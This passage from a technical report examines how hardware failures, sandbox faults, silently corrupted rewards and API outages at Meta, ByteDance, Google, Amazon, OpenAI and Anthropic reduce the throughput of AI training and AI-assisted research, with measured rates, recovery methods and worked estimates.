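The study also estimated the effective training time ratio, the share of a job's elapsed time spent on progress that is kept. Its version counts time in the queue as lost and is meant to exclude failures caused by users' own code. For runs on 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs, the ratio was about 0.9, though this figure rests partly on assumptions. The researchers couldn't reliably track the time jobs lost to checkpoints and restarts, so they assumed that each took five minutes and that jobs saved checkpoints at the Young-Daly interval.

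On 12,000 GPUs, the same assumptions give a ratio of only about 0.74. Kokolis and colleagues calculate that reaching 0.9 would require checkpoints that take around ten seconds, or a failure rate of about 1 instead of 6.5.

The failure rate also varied over the year, from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days, as a driver bug came and went and a handful of machines developed bad network links. The researchers identified 40 "lemon" servers that kept failing although they passed the normal checks. Removing such servers cut the failure rate of jobs with 512 or more GPUs from 14% to 4%. Failures in one job could also disrupt other users' work. One job with 1,024 GPUs crashed and restarted 35 times, and because it had high priority, it pushed other jobs off the cluster 548 times.

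Meta's other report covers a single large run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training on 16,000 newer H100 GPUs, with 419 unexpected interruptions and 47 planned ones. Hardware faults, confirmed or suspected, caused about 78% of the unexpected ones. They came every 3.1 hours on average, so the worked example above is close to this run. (Wan and colleagues cite the run as having a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but that number matches all 466 interruptions, including planned maintenance.)

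The run still achieved more than 90% effective training time, which Meta defines as time spent on useful training divided by elapsed time. It therefore lost less than 17 minutes per interruption on average, including time spent saving checkpoints. Automation handled nearly all of the interruptions, and people had to do significant manual work only three times.

### Larger and newer runs

ByteDance trained a model on 9,600 GPUs for three months with an effective training time ratio of up to 97%. This ratio is productive training time divided by elapsed time over the whole job. ByteDance also tracks it over a moving one-hour window, because the whole-job average hides short drops. The system handled 175 incidents during the run, or about two a day. If the ratio had stayed at 97% throughout, an average of about 22 minutes would have been lost per incident.

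Twenty of the 175 incidents were restarts that engineers chose to make to change the code or data. A second, month-long job had 31 such restarts out of 125 incidents. These changes, with other tuning, raised the two runs' chip efficiency to 1.25 and 1.58 times its starting level. A laboratory that avoided restarts to protect its ratio would have trained more slowly. ByteDance gets most of the benefit with little extra downtime by holding less urgent changes until the next failure, when the job has to restart anyway.

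ByteDance has also nearly eliminated the trade-off in the Young-Daly formula. Its jobs copy their state to the memory of other machines when the network is idle, which pauses training for a few hundredths of a second. Saving after every step therefore slows training by less than 0.9%, and a crash destroys very little work.

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 TPU chips, spread over multiple data centres, and hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. When this happened, the software usually dropped the affected slice of chips and continued at about 97% of full speed while the slice recovered. These interruptions lasted tens of seconds each, whereas waiting for replacement machines would have taken ten minutes or more. Google reports that the chips were computing 93.4% of the time. About half of the remaining time was lost switching to fewer chips, which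 is consistent with four interruptions an hour of 30 seconds each (3.3% of the time). The other half was lost in rare cases where this method failed.

*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives the run's goodput, defined as the rate of effective training progress, as 93%. This seems generous, because the Gemini Team reports that about 4.5% of the computed steps were replays, or rollbacks made while debugging the model. Excluding those steps, about 89% of the time went to progress that was kept. Some of that loss came from problems with the model, so 89% understates the hardware's reliability. Google's goodput for the first Gemini models was higher, at 97%, but that was for a smaller system.

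Salpekar and colleagues report 95% to 97% effective training time for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs at Meta. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with about 3.8 in the Llama 3 run. It was therefore interrupted roughly every two and a half hours, only a little more often than Llama 3 was on half as many GPUs. Faulty GPU computation had been the top cause of interruptions, but Meta had reduced it to 7% of them. Faults in the GPUs' memory became the leading cause, followed by problems with connections inside the servers, partly because of a firmware bug in the storage drives.

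### The step to 100,000 chips

For a cluster of about 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues give one failure every 18 minutes and a synchronous recovery time of up to ten minutes. If recovery took the full ten minutes, only eight of every 18 minutes, or 44%, would be left for training. Some of that time would also go to repeating work lost in the crash. Meta normally saves its permanent checkpoints every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, so a synchronous run that failed every 18 minutes would often crash before reaching the next checkpoint.

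Their remedy is to give up strict synchrony. They split 98,000 GPUs into 12 groups, each with a complete copy of the model. When a chip fails, its group stops and the other 11 continue. The recovering group copies the current state from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zero for the step it missed, after which all 12 have the same model again. In a test at full scale, a failure and recovery stopped the whole run for about three minutes in total. In every 18 minutes, the run then trains at full speed for eight minutes and at 11/12 of full speed for seven, for an average of 80% of full speed.

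The test was a single short run, and half of the three-minute delay came from two causes that the team has since found ways to remove. Losing a group might also change what the model learns, since each step uses less data. The researchers tested this with smaller models on 256 GPUs. Failures caused some temporary fluctuation, but the final models were about as good.

The 18-minute interval between failures also deserves some caution, because it fits the rate of 6.5 that Kokolis and colleagues measured on older chips. The 32,000-GPU job's rate of 2.3 interruptions would give one failure about every 50 minutes at this scale, and the synchronous method would then achieve 80% and the new one about 93%. A new cluster may well start out closer to the 18-minute interval, because engineers haven't yet found its weak machines and firmware bugs.

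*Leto* handles failures that kill the training program but leave the chip usable. It keeps the model's state outside the program that crashes and has a second program ready on the same machine to take over. In tests on up to 72 GPUs, it recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as the best alternatives. In a simulation of 131,072 GPUs with such a failure every ten minutes, more than 95% of the time was productive. But the simulation didn't include failures that need new hardware, which are common. At ByteDance, restarting on the same machines resolved only 23% of failures in its large jobs, although another study that Kim and colleagues cite found 73% on 256 GPUs.

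| Run | Chips | Share of time | What the share counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta research clusters, 2024 | 2,048–4,096 | about 90% | Counts queueing as lost; assumes checkpoint and restart times |
| Meta, Llama 3, 2024 | 16,000 | over 90% | Useful training over elapsed time |
| ByteDance, 2025 | 9,600 | up to 97% | Productive over elapsed time, with restarts for code changes counted as lost |
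| Google, Gemini 2.5, 2025 | several groups of 8,960 | 93.4% | Time computing, including steps the run later repeated |
| Meta, 2026 | 32,000 | 95–97% | Effective training time |
| Meta, 2026 | 98,000 | 80% | Calculated from one test and an assumed failure rate |

### What failures cost now

A well-equipped laboratory now loses about 3% to 7% of its training time to interruptions on runs with up to about 30,000 chips, or perhaps 10% including repeated steps. At around 100,000 chips, the loss is probably between 7% and 20% with methods that let most of the run continue when some chips fail. These figures exclude time lost to slow machines, because a run at reduced speed still counts as productive. They also come from three companies that invest heavily in reliability and chose to publish their results, so the typical loss may be higher.

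A laboratory could make up for a 5% loss by buying slightly more than 5% more chips, so the loss is expensive but doesn't much slow research. Without the engineering, the loss would be far larger. Google's four interruptions an hour, at ten minutes each, would have taken 40 minutes of every hour.

Much of the engineering is writing and maintaining software. ByteDance's system runs to about 40,000 lines of code. Meta built a simulator that imitates a 100,000-GPU run on ordinary processors, because it couldn't keep a cluster of that size free for testing. Using the simulator, engineers found that the procedure for agreeing on which groups were healthy would take nine seconds, and they cut this to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready.

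Google handles some of these failures in hardware. Its TPU clusters connect blocks of 64 chips through optical switches, so any spare block can replace a broken one. A job on 2,048 chips needs 512 host computers, and if each were up 99.9% of the time, all 512 would be up at once only 60% of the time. Google's newest training cluster can run four jobs of this size and still have 16 spare blocks. Its chips also repeat some of their calculations when idle, and Jouppi and colleagues report that this has found defective chips that every other test missed.

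People still do the hardest diagnostic work. Automation can replace a dead GPU in minutes, but engineers took hours or days to find the seven servers that caused Meta's 37 interruptions from corrupted numbers. Agents may be able to take over some of this work, as Claude did with Anthropic's crashing jobs. The work also starts again with every new generation of hardware. Wan and colleagues write that diagnostic tools lag behind new GPUs, and that their methods for isolating faulty machines are most valuable when a cluster is new.

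## Failures in reinforcement learning runs and everyday experiments

A laboratory trains its largest models only a few times a year, and it decides how to train them by running many smaller experiments. Most experiments therefore run on tens or hundreds of chips, and a result that arrives a day late delays any work that builds on it. Hardware failures rarely stop jobs of this size (on Meta's research clusters, they affected only 0.2% of all jobs). Problems with the software and shared services that the jobs depend on are a bigger obstacle.

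*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 122 training runs at Amazon over two weeks in October 2026. Of these, 87 used 16 GPUs each and the rest used 64 each. At the higher failure rate that Kokolis and colleagues measured at Meta, a three-hour run on 16 GPUs has about a 1 in 600 chance of a hardware failure.

Other incidents did far more damage. When the Amazon team tried to add 48 configurations to one group of runs, attempting each twice, 67 runs died or never started. Of those, 29 failed when many runs started at once, 27 during updates to the machines they ran on, and ten in an unexplained stall. The incidents wasted up to 4,850 GPU-hours, as much as 28 average runs use. In the original 122 runs, the known losses were at most about 2% of GPU time, though the team could quantify the losses from only ten of the 41 incidents it recorded.

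### The parts of a reinforcement learning run

Amazon's runs used reinforcement learning, a method laboratories use to teach models to work as agents. The model attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt, called a rollout, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring rollouts more likely. In a coding task, the model reads a bug report and then alternates between writing commands and reading their output, often for dozens of turns. The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and programs.

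| Stage | What happens | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generation | GPUs run the model, which writes the next command | The inference program crashes and interrupts many rollouts |
| Sandbox | Ordinary processors run the command and return its output | The sandbox starts slowly, or runs out of memory or disk space |
| Reward | Tests or a second model score the finished rollout | Tests time out or run under the wrong settings |
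| Update | Training GPUs adjust the model and send out the new version | One failed chip stops all the training GPUs |

The number of sandboxes can be very large. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) mentions up to 32,000 on about 400 machines.

Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollArt*, timed the stages of training a small model on coding tasks with 32 GPUs. A step took 366 seconds on average, of which generation took 54%, updating the model 23% and starting the sandboxes 15%. Steps with sandbox failures averaged 513 seconds. In production at Alibaba, where some of the researchers work, such failures happen in about one step in ten. At that rate, they would lengthen the average step by only about 4%.

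### Waiting for the slowest rollout

In synchronous reinforcement learning, the update waits until every rollout in the batch has finished. If a batch has 512 rollouts and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting stuck, about 40% of steps contain a stuck rollout. Healthy rollouts also vary widely in duration. *Heddle* (2026) finds that a coding agent's slowest rollout can take over four times as long as the median. According to *Seer* (2025), waiting for the last few long rollouts can take up nearly half of the rollout time.

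A sandbox that crashes late in a rollout loses the model's edited files and running programs, so the usual remedy is to restart the rollout. In *Belayer*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) made sandboxes crash with a 1% probability per action, and restarting from scratch made the rollout stage 48.7% longer. Rollouts in these tests could have up to 20 rounds, so a 1% risk per action would end as many as 18% of them early.

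One solution is to copy the sandbox's files and running programs while the sandbox is idle, waiting for the model to write its next command. After a crash, the system restores the copy along with the matching part of the conversation, because otherwise the model might rely on edits that the sandbox no longer contains. This method reduced the slowdown from 48.7% to 1.5%.

Asynchronous designs avoid much of the waiting. The simplest change lets each sandbox proceed at its own pace, instead of making all of them finish an action before the model writes the next one. In *Part II: ROLL Flash* (2025), this cut a coding agent's training time from 10.2 hours to 8.3, even though the update still waited for the whole batch.

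A fully asynchronous system also updates the model while rollouts continue. Gao and colleagues' system was about twice as fast as a synchronous one, though some of the gain came from matching tasks to suitable chips. The drawback is that the model learns partly from rollouts by an older version of itself. Their system discards rollouts that began more than one version ago, but *Seer* reports that many practitioners still prefer synchronous training because its results are more stable.

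An unreliable service can go unnoticed in asynchronous training. In one group of 35 Amazon runs, about 9% of attempts to start a sandbox session failed, mostly because a service that had to approve each new sandbox was unreachable. A single retry reduced the failure rate to about 3%, and because training continued on other rollouts, the failures wasted at most 39 GPU-hours.

Shorter waits for sandboxes may not speed up training. Yan and colleagues prepared the grading sandboxes in advance, which cut the typical wait from 6.2 seconds to 0.12. In three pairs of runs, they found no clear gain in speed after the first step, and the runs with prepared sandboxes reserved about two and a half times as much processor time.

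### Restarting only the part that failed

Some GPUs generate rollouts and others update the model, so a failure in one group needn't stop the other. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that restarts the two groups separately. It replaces a failed generation machine in 119 seconds while the others keep running, whereas restarting the whole job takes over 300 seconds. If a training machine fails, the system replaces it with a generation machine, and the remaining generation machines keep producing rollouts.

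The researchers tested this by causing one training failure every ten steps. On the task with the largest gain, the effective training time ratio was over 80%, compared with 60% for full restarts. Training finished 8% to 17% sooner, which is probably the better measure because repeated rollouts count as useful time in the ratio. Real failures are much rarer, so the usual gain would be smaller.

Such a system also has to distinguish broken machines from idle ones. In pretraining, a GPU that stops computing while the others work has probably failed, but in reinforcement learning it may just be waiting for a sandbox to finish a test. Chen and colleagues' software therefore waits until a generation machine has produced no text for 60 seconds and sends it a message to see whether it responds.

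Zhou, Hu and colleagues make recovery faster still by keeping a second copy of the inference program ready on the same GPUs, where it can use the model already in memory. The copy takes over in about a second. In their test, one crash lengthened a training step by 1.2%, compared with 8.7% when the program had to start from scratch. This works only for software crashes that leave the GPU working.

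### Reliability engineering at Google DeepMind

Everyday experiments need much simpler protection, and researchers don't always add it. In a 2026 interview, The Prodcast's *The One With Damion Yates and Building AI systems*, the engineer Damion Yates describes moving to DeepMind from another part of Google about ten years earlier. DeepMind then had 100 to 200 people, and nobody coordinated reliability. His colleagues mainly wanted someone to raise their chip quota when they ran out. When one pool of chips was full, a researcher would wave to everyone else to start using another. Yates built tools that measured GPU use and sent warnings before a pool filled up.

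Some experiments crashed simply because a request for data from another service failed. Google designs its services on the assumption that callers will try again, so Yates suggested adding a retry, which the researchers thought was "a genius idea".

He also taught new staff to save checkpoints, but a few said they would hope the job worked and rerun it if it didn't. That can be the right choice for short jobs. At the Meta failure rate used above, a three-hour job without checkpoints on 16 GPUs would lose about nine seconds on average to hardware failures, too little to justify writing checkpointing code. A two-week job without checkpoints on the same machines would lose about 32 hours. Actual losses would be higher because software faults also stop jobs.

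When DeepMind got access to another data centre, researchers used it to double the number of experiments instead of making existing ones more resilient. Yates objects that this only added points of failure. But keeping half the chips in reserve would have halved the number of experiments all year to protect against occasional outages. Making important jobs able to restart in either data centre would probably have meant giving up fewer experiments.

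Experiments could also disrupt other people's work. Researchers could make a job enormous by adding zeros to one setting. Yates taught them that if engineers from another team, such as Gmail, then asked whether they had just started something, they should stop the job and see whether the problem went away. Amazon's team lost up to 1,145 GPU-hours in a similar accident, when one evaluation requested sandboxes so quickly that it overwhelmed the approval service, which other jobs also needed.

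When one of DeepMind's largest jobs stops, its chips stay reserved for up to an hour, because restarting the job is quicker than moving smaller experiments in and out. DeepMind keeps the size of these jobs confidential, but if one used 10,000 chips, an hour of waiting would waste as much chip time as 57 of Amazon's average runs use.

Yates didn't see outages as critical at first. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had told staff that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) was ten years away, so an hour's outage would make it "10 years plus an hour". But later in the interview, Yates recalls being told that research scientists were DeepMind's most expensive resource, and says they shouldn't be left idle, unable to build code or launch experiments.

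Both points can be right, because the first is about delay and the second is about the total work lost. If everyone resumes where they stopped, an hour's outage delays the goal by an hour at most. But if 150 researchers can't work during that hour, the laboratory loses 150 hours of work, nearly a month of one person's time.

### Jobs that finish with wrong results

A fault that lets a job finish can look like evidence against the idea the job was testing. When a job crashes, researchers at least know that something is wrong, so nobody would have mistaken the tens of thousands of crashed jobs at Anthropic for a scientific result.

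*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training problems that the team first blamed on the learning algorithm. During early training of a coding model, runs sometimes crashed, and more often the rewards rose only slowly. The team put considerable effort into tuning the algorithm's settings and trying new variants. An audit then found that about 16% of rollouts contained a failure caused by the sandbox. In one group of faults, settings applied when a sandbox started overrode the system's configuration, and the grading program gave the wrong verdict on 6% to 7% of samples. After the team fixed most of the faults, the overall error rate fell below 2% and training collapses became about a tenth as frequent.

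If 6.5% of pass-or-fail rewards flip at random, the average difference in reward between correct and incorrect solutions shrinks by 13%. Training still works, but more slowly, as it would with a mediocre algorithm. If the flips always affect the same tasks, the model learns the wrong behaviour on those tasks.

The effect can be much larger. In *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), agents trained in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, got stuck at a score of about 47 because of silent corruption in the environment. After the researchers stabilised it, agents trained with comparable recipes scored 73 to 74. This wasn't a controlled comparison, but anyone who had judged the recipes by the first score could have discarded a good idea.

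One remedy is to leave out rollouts that the infrastructure spoiled, as *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) also recommends, but these can be hard to identify. A server fault and an infinite loop in the agent's code can both end in a timeout, but only the loop is the agent's failure and should score zero. A fault can also change what the agent does next. When Zhou, Hu and colleagues inserted an artificial out-of-memory error, the model treated it as part of the task, changed course and did not find the real bug.

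Grading can go wrong even when every machine works. Yan and colleagues graded 500 reference solutions under different conditions. The verdict changed for 15 of them, and in 11 of those cases it depended on whether the sandbox had internet access. Two other tasks had tests that accepted an empty solution. Amazon now checks before training that each task's tests accept the reference solution and reject an empty one.

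Learning curves are a poor way to notice corrupted data in a reinforcement learning run. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, altered data passing between the environment and the training program in four simulated control tasks. When they changed up to 10% of the values, a test that checked the learning curve for a minimum improvement caught at most one faulty run in ten. In a separate experiment, they replaced every reward with zero. Zero is the best possible score on two of the tasks, so on those tasks the log showed perfect results for models that performed badly.

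Most of the faults did little harm to the trained models. Of 728 faulty runs that looked normal, only five produced clearly worse models. But the runs used small tasks with frequent rewards. Language-model agents that get a single pass-or-fail reward after dozens of actions may be more vulnerable to such faults, as the AppWorld result suggests.

The damage from a silent fault depends mainly on how long it goes unnoticed. Suppose a laboratory starts ten experiments a day, each using about 175 GPU-hours like Amazon's average run. A crash wastes at most 175 GPU-hours. If a wrong setting in a shared system goes unnoticed for two weeks, it spoils 140 experiments, or about 24,500 GPU-hours. Researchers then have to work out which conclusions relied on those experiments and repeat any later work that built on them. If agents launch experiments ten times as fast, the same fault spoils 1,400 experiments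 in two weeks.

Checks take little time by comparison. Gou and Lu recorded the data on both sides of the boundary and compared the two records. This caught every fault they injected there in the three tasks where they tried it. It added about 3% to training time in the one task where they measured the added time. For the laboratory above, 3% is equivalent to about 110 experiments a year, so the check would save at least as many experiments as it displaced if it caught one two-week fault a year. It can't catch a grading program that gives the wrong verdict in the first place. Catching that requires tests with known answers, like Amazon's.

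## Outages and shortages of the models that do the research

The agents that launch these experiments run on a laboratory's model servers. If the servers fail or run out of capacity, the agents stop, even if all the training chips are working.

### How a model answers a request

*Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a 2026 talk by Alex Palcuie, an engineer who keeps Claude running at Anthropic, traces a request through the company's servers. The request goes from the edge of the network to a front end, which checks that the sender has quota left and decides whether to admit the request. Admitted requests go to the inference servers, whose chips run the model. Anthropic uses three kinds of chip, spread over several cloud providers.

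The chips first process the whole prompt in one parallel pass, called prefill. They then write the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, in a phase called decode. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so a naive program would process the entire text again for every token. To write 1,000 tokens, it would process about half a million (1 + 2 + ... + 1,000).

Real servers save their earlier work instead. Processing a token produces vectors called keys and values, which never change and are used to process later tokens. The key-value cache stores them, so the chips process each token only once. A single cache can take up gigabytes, and Palcuie describes it as fragile.

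A request can fail at any point on this path. On 25 July 2026, an incompatible configuration update at OpenAI broke a service that users need to log in. For 85 minutes in total, some users got errors from ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the API, through which programs call the models. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) describes a fault at the next step, where mismatched settings made the load balancer send too much traffic to some servers. On 4 March 2026, a scheduling system at OpenAI ran a large batch of queued infrastructure actions all at once, which left the models short of capacity for half an hour.

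### Why losing the cache overloads a service

Agents benefit from the cache more than most chat users do, because they make many calls that each build on a long history. Suppose an agent has accumulated 100,000 tokens of files, commands and results, and its next call adds 1,000. Prefill has to process only the 1,000 new tokens with the cache, but all 101,000 without it.

If a service handles mostly calls like this one, losing 1% of the caches doubles its prefill work (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 101 = 2), and losing 5% multiplies it by six. The surge ends once the servers have rebuilt the caches, but until then requests may time out, and programs that retry them add to the load.

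Palcuie says such incidents happen quite often with Claude. On his graphs, requests roughly double when errors appear, and then both fall together. The remedy is to fix the cache, but Claude regularly misdiagnoses the pattern as a rush of new customers, which it resembles.

### Public outages up to August 2024

Providers list their incidents on public status pages. In the peer-reviewed study *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) collected these records up to August 2024 for eight services from OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI.

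A new incident affected OpenAI's API every 5.6 days on average and Anthropic's every 5.2 days. The median incident took 74 minutes to resolve at OpenAI's API and 46 minutes at Anthropic's. The means were much longer, at 2.6 hours for OpenAI and 2.8 hours for Anthropic, because a few incidents lasted more than a day.

These resolution times overstate how long users had trouble, because users could often work normally while the companies checked that a fix had worked. That checking took up 60% of the resolution time for OpenAI's API and 48% for Anthropic's.

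Measured availability also depends heavily on what counts as downtime. Anthropic's API had an open incident about 2.2% of the time (2.8 hours in every 5.2 days). Counting all of that time as downtime would give an availability of 97.8%, but Chu and colleagues put it at 99.92%, partly because most of the 80 incidents never became outages. All 25 outages were partial, and the study counts a partial outage as 30% as bad as a full one, applying OpenAI's weighting to every provider. Without that weighting, the availability of Anthropic's API would have been 99.72%, which is the better figure for a user unlucky enough to be affected by every partial outage.

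About 72% of Anthropic's incidents hit all three of its services in the study, while 58% of OpenAI's hit only one. Incidents at both companies were more common on weekdays and peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time. An agent that works through nights and weekends therefore encounters fewer incidents per hour than someone who works office hours in California.

### The record for 2026

By 2026, Anthropic's services were less reliable than in the study, though they improved over the summer. The table gives the uptime Anthropic published on 10 June (Anthropic, 2026) and 26 August, and OpenAI's figures for an earlier period (OpenAI, 2026). It also converts each percentage into hours over 90 days.

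| Period | Chat service | API | Coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 98.82% (25 hours down) | 99.17% (18 hours) | 99.02% (21 hours) |
| Anthropic, 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.36% (14 hours) | 99.46% (12 hours) | 99.38% (13 hours) |
| OpenAI, December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.91% (2 hours) | 99.99% (13 minutes) | 100% |

In the period to June, Anthropic's API was down for about ten times the share of time that Chu and colleagues found. If Anthropic's page also gives partial outages a 30% weight, a user affected by every partial outage could have lost up to 39 hours, rather than 12, in the 90 days to August.

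OpenAI's numbers look far better, but they cover different months and average over all customers, models and types of error, so a failure of one model can barely change them. OpenAI also had repeated disruptions in July. On the 25th, The Next Web (2026) counted the company's fourth in four days.

Incident counts give a rough idea of how often things went wrong. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026) and the same tracker's page for Claude, Pingoru (2026), total the entries on the official status pages:

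| Month in 2026 | Claude | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | 36 | 29 |
| May | 36 | 30 |
| June | 43 | 31 |
| July | 44 | 35 |
| August | 22 | 22 |
| September | 9 | 40 |
| October | 6 (first 23 days) | 43 |

OpenAI's totals are a poor basis for ranking the two companies because they cover all its products and include many entries that wouldn't affect a research agent, such as problems with advertising accounts and declined Mastercard payments. The change within Claude's column is more informative. In June, a new incident began every 17 hours on average, so a 12-hour agent run had about a 49% chance of avoiding one. In September, the average gap was 80 hours and the chance was 86%.

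User complaints also suggest that AI services had reliability problems in early 2026. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026) reports an analysis by the company Ookla, which counted days when complaints about a service exceeded ten times their usual level. Four major AI apps had a total of six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

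Incidents varied a lot in length. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates for Opus 4.5* (2026) describes one that stayed open for nearly six hours on 20 July, although engineers had a fix in place after four. Anthropic listed nine incidents between 3 and 17 November. Four concerned things like payments and calendar tools. The other five affected the models or Claude Code and lasted between four minutes and two and a half hours each, for a total of six hours.

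### The incident of 23 November

At 09:50 UTC on 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was investigating errors in Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and other Claude models. The errors affected the chat service, the API, Claude Code and Cowork. Engineers identified the cause within eight minutes and deployed a fix at 10:08. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) gives the duration as 78 minutes, because the tracker did not record a full return to normal until 11:08.

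An agent may therefore have had trouble for 18 minutes or for 78, depending on how quickly the errors faded after the fix. Some of its requests probably got through even at the start, since Anthropic reported elevated errors rather than a complete outage.

Switching to another Claude model is little help while all of them are failing, but it can help later because models often recover at different times. An incident at Anthropic that began at 15:08 UTC on 5 June 2026 affected five models. Opus 4.6 recovered after 17 minutes, Opus 4.8 after 111 minutes and Opus 4.5 after 141 minutes. An agent that could switch to Opus 4.6 could have resumed work about an hour and a half sooner than one that had to wait for Opus 4.8.

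A second provider offers more protection, as long as the two don't fail together. But on 3 September 2026, an incident affecting Claude overlapped for 85 minutes with one affecting ChatGPT and Codex (Pulsetic, *Elevated errors for multiple models*, 2026; Pulsetic, *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex*, 2026). Both were partial, so many requests would still have succeeded.

Chu and colleagues conclude that failures at different providers weren't correlated, but their data leave some room for doubt. ChatGPT had an outage on 24% of the days when Claude had one (seven of 29), compared with 11% of all days. Seven is a small number, and some overlap is natural when both companies have more trouble on weekdays. But customers who leave one failing service may also overload the next.

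### How outages start and spread

A major OpenAI outage in December 2024 came from an attempt to improve reliability. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), the company installed a new monitoring service on all its clusters on 11 December. The clusters run on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines. Each cluster has a control plane, which administers it, and a data plane, where the models run.

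The monitoring service made every machine send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, and each request took more work in a larger cluster, so the total load grew roughly with the square of the number of machines. A test cluster of 50 machines would have only one ten-thousandth of the load of a cluster of 5,000. OpenAI's test cluster showed no problem, but the control planes of most of its large clusters failed.

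The models could have kept running without the control plane if programs had not also used it to look up one another's network addresses. Each machine kept a temporary copy of the addresses, which hid the damage for up to 20 minutes while the installation continued elsewhere. As the copies expired, programs could no longer find each other, and their new look-ups added to the load on the control plane.

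Alerts reached engineers at 3:13 p.m., and by 3:16 they knew the cause. They needed to remove the monitoring service, but they could do that only through the control plane, which was too overloaded to respond. They tried shrinking the clusters, blocking new requests to the control plane, and giving it more machines, all at once. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38. Some clusters took longer because so many programs were restarting and downloading files at the same time.

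An agent that found the cause instantly would have shortened the outage, which lasted more than four hours, by only three minutes. OpenAI's main remedies were gradual installation with better monitoring, emergency access to the control plane, and a data plane that can keep working without it.

Operators can sometimes recover from an outage by moving work to infrastructure that is still healthy. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) attributes errors on 26 and 27 March to a slow network, which disrupted communication between parts of the serving system. Engineers moved the affected work to healthy machines. Sonnet 4.6 recovered first, while Opus 4.6 kept producing some errors for at least another hour and a half.

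A supplier can also cause an outage. On 23 July 2026, failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider cut off traffic to and from one region that OpenAI uses. Service began to recover after three and a half hours, but then the provider's automatic protection against floods of malicious traffic disrupted it again. The whole incident lasted nearly seven hours.

### Repairing a model without the model

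OpenAI's engineers were locked out because they needed the broken system to fix it. A laboratory that uses its own model to diagnose faults can end up in the same position. Palcuie now often opens Claude before looking at his monitoring dashboards. According to the conference's introduction to his talk, he has to "fix Claude without Claude" when it goes down.

Suppose engineers can fix a training cluster in one hour with a model's help and in two hours without it. If the cluster and the model fail independently, and the model is up 99.5% of the time, it will be unavailable for one cluster failure in 200, which adds 18 seconds to the average repair. But if one cluster failure in five comes from a network or power fault that also takes down the model, those shared faults add 12 minutes to the average. Relying on the model for repairs is therefore mostly a problem when the same fault takes down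 both systems.

A fault in a login system can affect several services at once. On 20 April 2026, a disruption to OpenAI's ChatGPT also stopped some users from logging in to Codex. On 24 August, two short failures at Anthropic prevented subscribers from connecting Claude Code. An engineer affected by such a fault can't use the model even if it is running normally.

The obvious precaution is a backup model that the same fault can't reach, such as a rival's model or an older one on separate machines. It needs its own login and network connection. Anthropic's figures give some reason to expect this to work. In the 90 days to 26 August, Claude for Government had no recorded downtime, while the ordinary chat service was down for about 14 hours. The government service may also have steadier traffic and fewer changes, so separation might not explain all of the difference.

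A model that is partly failing can still help with its own repair. On New Year's Eve 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was returning more and more errors, and Palcuie asked Claude Code to investigate. It traced the errors to about 200 accounts all sending exactly 22 images, and then to some 4,000 fraudulent accounts. The errors affected an image-processing step that Palcuie's own requests presumably didn't use.

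### What a laboratory's own agents lose

Public status pages describe the service that customers get. A laboratory's own agents may run on separate machines, or on models that it hasn't released, so they can keep working through a public outage or fail when the public service is fine.

Even when agents share the public servers, they can get around many errors by retrying. While the March incident was still open, the error rate for Opus 4.6 fell to about 0.4%, according to Anthropic updates that bolt.new copied to its status page. At that rate, an agent that makes 500 calls and never retries has an 87% chance of hitting at least one error. If it retries each failed call once, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one call fails twice is 0.8%.

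If internal agents nevertheless had the same 99.46% availability as Anthropic's API in the summer of 2026, the laboratory would lose 0.54% of its AI labour. In the production function used earlier, with ten units of labour and one of compute, that would reduce research output by about 0.05% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and by about 0.4% if it is 2. Counting partial outages as full outages could roughly triple both estimates. The estimates exclude the work an agent loses when an error ends a long run that it can't resume, but they are small compared with the 3% to 7% of training time that large training runs lose to interruptions.

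### When every server works but there aren't enough

A shortage can slow agents without any machine failing. On 16 June 2026, IsDown (2026) recorded an OpenAI incident in which Codex users saw a message that their selected model was "at capacity". On 10 November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 returned overload errors for four minutes. A busy service may refuse requests, which produces such errors, or accept them and make them wait.

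Queueing theory shows how quickly the waiting can grow. Let u be the utilisation, the share of time a server is busy. In the simplest model, one server handles requests that arrive at random, and the time each request takes also varies randomly, around an average called the service time. If L requests are in the system on average, a new request waits L service times for the others and then takes one itself, so it spends L + 1 service times there. During each service time, u new requests arrive on average. The number in the system is the arrival rate multiplied by the time each request spends there, so L = u(L + 1), which gives

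mean wait = u/(1 − u) service times.

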